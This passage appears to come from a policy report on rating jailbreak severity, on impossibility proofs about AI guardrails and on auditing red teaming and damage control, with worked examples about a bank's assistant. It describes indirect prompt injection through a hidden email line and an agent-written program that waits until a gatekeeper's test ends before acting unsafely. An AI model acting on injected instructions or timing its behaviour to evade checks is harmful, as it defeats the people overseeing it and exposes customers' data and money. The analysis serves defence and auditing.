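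A severity level is also an imperfect guide to what a supplier should fix first. Resilient Cyber looks for lessons in two systems that the software industry uses alongside CVSS. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates how likely attackers are to use a flaw in the next 30 days. With Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, an organisation answers a series of questions to decide, for example, whether to act now or wait for the next routine update. One of the questions is whether attackers are already using the flaw. Anthropic's four axes don't include this question, although a rater could treat attackers' use of a jailbreak as a reason to raise its level.

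### What the ratings leave out

Anthropic's draft covers only cyber attacks. A jailbreak that helped someone make a biological weapon would need a different scale, because the draft defines capability gain in terms of hacking. Fable 5's cyber filters should block phishing that delivers malware, but they don't cover fraud without malware. The phishing message from the bank's assistant might therefore get no rating if it only asked strangers for their passwords. The draft also excludes techniques that reveal a system prompt. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its own products, but the bank's supplier may want to keep its prompt secret.

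Indirect prompt injection fits the axes poorly. The merchant with the hidden line in his email wants a customer's account details, not expert help with hacking, and none of the axes measures the loss of that data. A rater could easily give his attack a capability gain of zero and rate it no further, although CVSS might rate it critical, as Microsoft rated EchoLeak. The three factors Ferreira lists for the Forum's system also leave out harm to a user's data. A contract would therefore need CVSS for attacks that take data or misuse the assistant's tools, and a jailbreak scale for attacks that get forbidden help from the assistant.

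### Who decides the rating

A developer that rates jailbreaks of its own models has a reason to rate them low. A critical rating could delay a release, trigger a repair deadline or, as in June, lead the government to intervene. The companies behind the proposal would be subject to it. *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), testimony by the Forum's executive director to a US House subcommittee, describes the Forum as an industry-supported body with six member firms. The members have some reason to check one another because they compete. Amazon, whose chief executive raised the alarm about Fable 5, is a member.

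Software companies such as Microsoft normally score their own flaws. A company that publishes a CVSS score also publishes its answer to each question, so anyone can recalculate the score and challenge a particular answer. An AI developer could do the same for a jailbreak by publishing its score on each axis while keeping the prompt secret. Outsiders would still struggle to check the capability gain, because they couldn't see what the model had produced. Anthropic's rule that a rater can't lower the provisional level offers little protection, since the same rater chooses the scores that determine that level.

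Honest raters may also disagree, because scoring capability gain requires knowing what the best hackers, scanners and rival models can already do, and that changes every few months. The dispute between Amodei and the White House was about severity, and a shared list of questions might have narrowed it without settling it. The scale also applies only after someone has found and reported a jailbreak. Researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 through a programme Anthropic has opened on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

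Adding up the scores can also rank a more dangerous jailbreak below a less dangerous one. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that gives attackers only a slight advantage but is easy, broad and public scores 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. One that gives expert-level help and is equally easy and broad, but is known only to a trusted tester, scores 4 + 4 + 4 + 0 = 12. The lower score is defensible while the technique stays secret, because attackers can't use it. But someone else may find it, and a developer that fixed jailbreaks strictly in order of total score would fix the more dangerous one second. A rater could use the power to raise a level in this case, and the contract should state whether the supplier, the bank or an outside tester has that power.

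## A proof that no fixed set of guardrails stops every jailbreak

Deadlines for fixing jailbreaks make sense only if people will keep finding new jailbreaks. Apostol Vassilev, lead author of NIST's taxonomy of attacks, argues in *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) that they always will. The paper appeared as a preprint in December 2025, and IEEE Security & Privacy published it in May 2026. On 9 June, NIST announced it as a mathematical proof that no finite set of guardrails is "universally robust against adversarial prompts".

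The theorem proves less than the announcement suggests. Vassilev's practical advice is still sound, and there are better reasons than the theorem to follow it.

### Policies, checkers and adversarial prompts

In Vassilev's paper, a policy is an organisation's rule about which prompts its AI system should block. The bank's policy might forbid requests for help with fraud. An adversarial prompt is text that the policy forbids, and Vassilev's example is a plain request for bomb-making instructions.

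Vassilev represents the guardrails as a checker, a program that receives a statement, such as "the policy forbids this prompt", and a proposed proof of it. The checker accepts only if the statement is true and it can verify the proof. The theorem is that for any checker, there is a true statement for which it will never accept a proof.

Real guardrails seldom require proof before blocking a message. The filter on the bank's assistant estimates how suspicious a message looks and can block it based on that estimate alone.

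### The proof, step by step

In 1931, Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of mathematical rules that can express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version, which concerns the complexity of a string of text, defined as the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million repetitions of "ab" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. A million letters chosen by rolling dice almost certainly have high complexity because a program can't do much better than store them all. Chaitin showed that any fixed proof system has a limit above which it can't prove how complex any particular string is.

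Vassilev applies this to forbidden prompts:

1. Choose a large number *n*, such as a million. For a forbidden prompt *x*, consider the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits".

2. This statement is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. There are only finitely many programs of *n* bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. But there are infinitely many forbidden prompts, since anyone can lengthen one by adding harmless text.

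3. Now write a search program. It goes through the forbidden prompts and all possible proofs, shortest first. If the checker accepts a proof that the statement is true of some prompt, the program prints that prompt and stops.

4. The search program is short. Only the number *n* changes, and writing a million in binary takes 20 bits. If the rest of the program takes 10,000 bits, the total is 10,020.

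5. Suppose the search succeeds. A program of 10,020 bits has then printed a prompt that, according to an accepted proof, no program of a million bits or fewer can print. That is a contradiction, so the search never succeeds.

6. The checker therefore never accepts a proof of the statement for any forbidden prompt, although the statement is true of infinitely many.

### The gap between complexity and jailbreaking

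Vassilev concludes from this that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy. That doesn't follow, because the statement the checker can't verify is about a prompt's complexity, not whether the policy forbids it. Suppose a customer types a million random letters followed by a plain request for a phishing message. It may be impossible to prove how complex the letters are, but a simple filter can find the request and block it. The search program in step 3 also has to go through the forbidden prompts, so the proof assumes that some procedure can already identify them.

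*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) builds on Vassilev's work with a tidier proof, which avoids the second problem but not the first. Hasan treats an AI system's input and output as a single record, and proves that when *n* is above some limit, a fixed verifier can't establish both that a record complies with a policy and that its complexity is greater than *n*. The verifier may still be able to establish compliance alone. For example, if the policy is that transfers must not exceed £10,000, a program can check the amount however complex the rest of the record is.

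The announcement's wording also has a simple counterexample. An assistant that refuses every message has a finite set of guardrails, and nobody can jailbreak it. The same is true of one that offers customers ten buttons with ten fixed answers. A theorem about jailbreaks therefore has to require that the system remain useful, and Vassilev's does not.

The proof above assumes prompts of unlimited length, but real models accept limited input. If a model accepts a million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10<sup>5,000,000</sup> possible prompts of that length. A table could in principle mark each one as allowed or forbidden. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this case and points out that no organisation has the resources to test every prompt. This makes complete testing impractical, but not logically impossible. One branch of the second proof also fails. It covers the case where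 the statement about complexity is false for every forbidden prompt, but a checker that doesn't verify a false statement is working correctly.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) raises another difficulty when it discusses how a related theorem applies to language models. Such theorems cover systems that are consistent and expressive enough, and a language model may be neither. For instance, it can give contradictory answers to different prompts. A filter built on a language model might therefore fall outside the theorem, but this would hardly reassure the bank, since jailbreakers look for that kind of inconsistency.

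Even if the theorem did establish that every useful set of guardrails can be defeated by some prompt, it would give no estimate of how long that prompt is, how hard it is to find or how much harm it could do. Vassilev emphasises that the proof gives attackers no method for constructing one.

### Better reasons to expect more jailbreaks

Vassilev's informal argument about language is more convincing than the theorem. He gives the example of a user who asks how people break the encryption that banks use. The user might want history, an academic explanation or instructions for an attack, and a filter that checks only the wording can't tell which. Taking more context into account can help, but a dishonest user can invent context.

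*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) proves that for some models, no input filter that runs much faster than the model can distinguish certain harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof requires the filter to accept innocent prompts with high probability, which excludes a filter that refuses everything. It relies on a standard cryptographic assumption that some puzzles take a minimum amount of computation to solve.

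This fits common practice. Developers usually make filters much smaller than the models they protect, because a large filter would be slow and expensive. However, Ball and colleagues prove only that such models exist, by constructing one for the purpose, so the bank's model may not be one of them.

Ball and colleagues also prove a limit on output filters, even ones that use more computation than the model. The proof applies only where harm is hard to recognise, such as in a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain kinds of client. An obvious phishing message is much easier to filter. They conclude that auditors need access to a model's internals, since filters that work from the outside can't guarantee safety.

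*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI agent and decides whether to let them run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain action. Seeing a program perform the action proves a violation, but no set of checkable rules can approve every safe program without also approving an unsafe one. The proof uses a program that runs a long calculation and performs the forbidden action only if the calculation ends. To approve every safe program of this kind and no unsafe ones, the gatekeeper would have to identify which calculations run forever, and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can do this.

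A time limit makes the question answerable, but in the worst case a reliable answer takes about as long as running the program. Alternatively, a gatekeeper can approve only programs of a simple, recognisable type, though this will reject many safe ones. The assistant with ten buttons uses the same approach.

Pérez-Acle also tested how often the problem arises by chance, using 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, an eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones, and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. A 128-step test missed none, whatever their length. But a program written to defeat the gatekeeper can wait until the test ends before doing anything unsafe. If jailbreaks are similar, the bank could test its assistant on a year of ordinary customer messages, find almost nothing wrong, and still learn little about what someone who studies its filter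 could do.

Melo and colleagues hold that developers could restrict AI to finite systems that always halt, and then in principle check them exhaustively, as Gumbau Mezquita (2026) reports in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*. Gumbau Mezquita replies that this would cover one fixed system at a time, and proves that no algorithm can determine in general whether a system will stay safe after it next modifies itself. The bank's supplier is in a better position than a developer of self-modifying systems, because it can test each new model before release.

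### What a certifier could truthfully state

A certifier can't truthfully state that nobody will ever jailbreak the bank's assistant. One success would refute the statement, and no number of failed attempts could confirm it. Pérez-Acle recommends that people who write requirements for programs base them on something the program visibly does, such as publishing a signed record before it acts, because a finite record can then settle whether it complied. The same approach works for certificates:

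| Possible statement (invented figures) | Evidence | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Four testers spent 160 hours attacking version 3.2 in November and found no universal jailbreak | Timesheets, prompts and answers | Whether better testers, or more time, would have found one |
| An automated search costing $5,000 found no universal jailbreak | The search program, its logs and the bills | Whether a different search would be cheaper |
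| The supplier blocked every critical jailbreak reported this year within three days | Dated reports and repeat tests | Whether it will be as quick next year |
| The assistant can't refund more than £50 without an employee's approval | The payment software's code and permissions | What else a jailbroken assistant could do |

The last row is also a claim about what will never happen, but ordinary software enforces the limit. Engineers can examine that software completely, as long as the assistant has no other way to make payments. The certifier would still need to attach a date and a version to the claim.

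The impossibility results are a weak excuse for a supplier's poor test score, because being unable to stop every conceivable attack doesn't prevent a supplier from stopping known ones. FAR.AI's tests of known techniques, for example, found no universal jailbreak for two of the four leading models.

### Auditing constant red teaming, updates and damage control

According to NIST's announcement, Vassilev's alternative to a fixed set of guardrails has three parts. Red teams constantly search for new adversarial prompts, developers update the guardrails against those prompts, and the organisation prepares to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. NIST contrasts this with a "one and done" approach to security. The announcement doesn't include an audit procedure, but an auditor could examine each part.

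To assess red teaming, the auditor could start with the hours testers worked each month, their skills and the attacks they tried. The records should show whether testers revised their attacks after a refusal or only repeated a fixed list. Nancy Wang, chief technology officer of the password company 1Password, recommends in Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* that changes to a model, its prompts or an agent's configuration automatically trigger a set of test attacks. An auditor can check this by choosing several recent changes and looking for test results from before each one was released.

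If a red team finds nothing for six months, the system may be very secure or the team may have stopped trying. To tell which, the auditor could ask an outside tester to find a jailbreak, then see whether the supplier's team finds it too.

To check updates, the auditor could sample reported jailbreaks and follow each from the first report to the fix. Someone should then try the attack again in different words and check that the assistant still answers honest questions on the same subject. Vassilev argues that updating makes attackers' work harder because prompts that beat the old rules may fail against the new ones. The benefit depends on how quickly the supplier blocks each new jailbreak. If somebody publishes one every 30 days and the supplier takes ten days to block it, customers can use a published jailbreak a third of the time. If the supplier takes one day, that falls to about 3%.

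The best way to audit damage control is to assume that the jailbreak has already worked. A tester could take the model's place in a copy of the bank's system, send commands directly to the assistant's tools, and try to steal money or read other customers' files. The auditor could also time each step of a rehearsal in which staff have to notice an attack, switch off the affected tool, reverse the payments and warn customers.

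For some actions, Hasan suggests a stricter method, in which each output comes with a proof that it complies with the policy. The bank's payment software could refuse any transfer that arrives without that proof. This works for rules that a program can state exactly, such as a limit on amounts. It would be much harder for phishing, because nobody has an exact definition that separates every phishing message from an honest request to update an account.

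### Making attacks too expensive

Vassilev aims to make finding a new exploit cost more than attackers can spend. Making the attack unprofitable may be enough against attackers who want money. Suppose a jailbreak costs £5,000 to find and lets a thief obtain refunds of £50 each from a bank. If the bank's software allows no more than 20 suspicious refunds a day and the supplier blocks the jailbreak within three days, the thief gets at most £3,000 and loses money. If either limit were missing, the thief could continue until the refunds covered the £5,000.

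But if four banks use the same assistant with the same limits, the same jailbreak could work on all of them, and the thief could take £12,000 for the same £5,000. NIST quotes Vassilev as saying that when hackers find such a weakness in one company's system, someone usually exploits it in another before long. Suppliers therefore need to share reports of jailbreaks quickly, and a certifier that measures the cost of an attack should consider how many other products it would work on.

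Vassilev concedes that continuous defence may be expensive and will provide only partial security. Attackers' costs can also start very low. FAR.AI estimated them at under $300 for two leading models. Some attackers don't need a profit. A government, for example, may pay far more than a thief would for help with a cyber attack.
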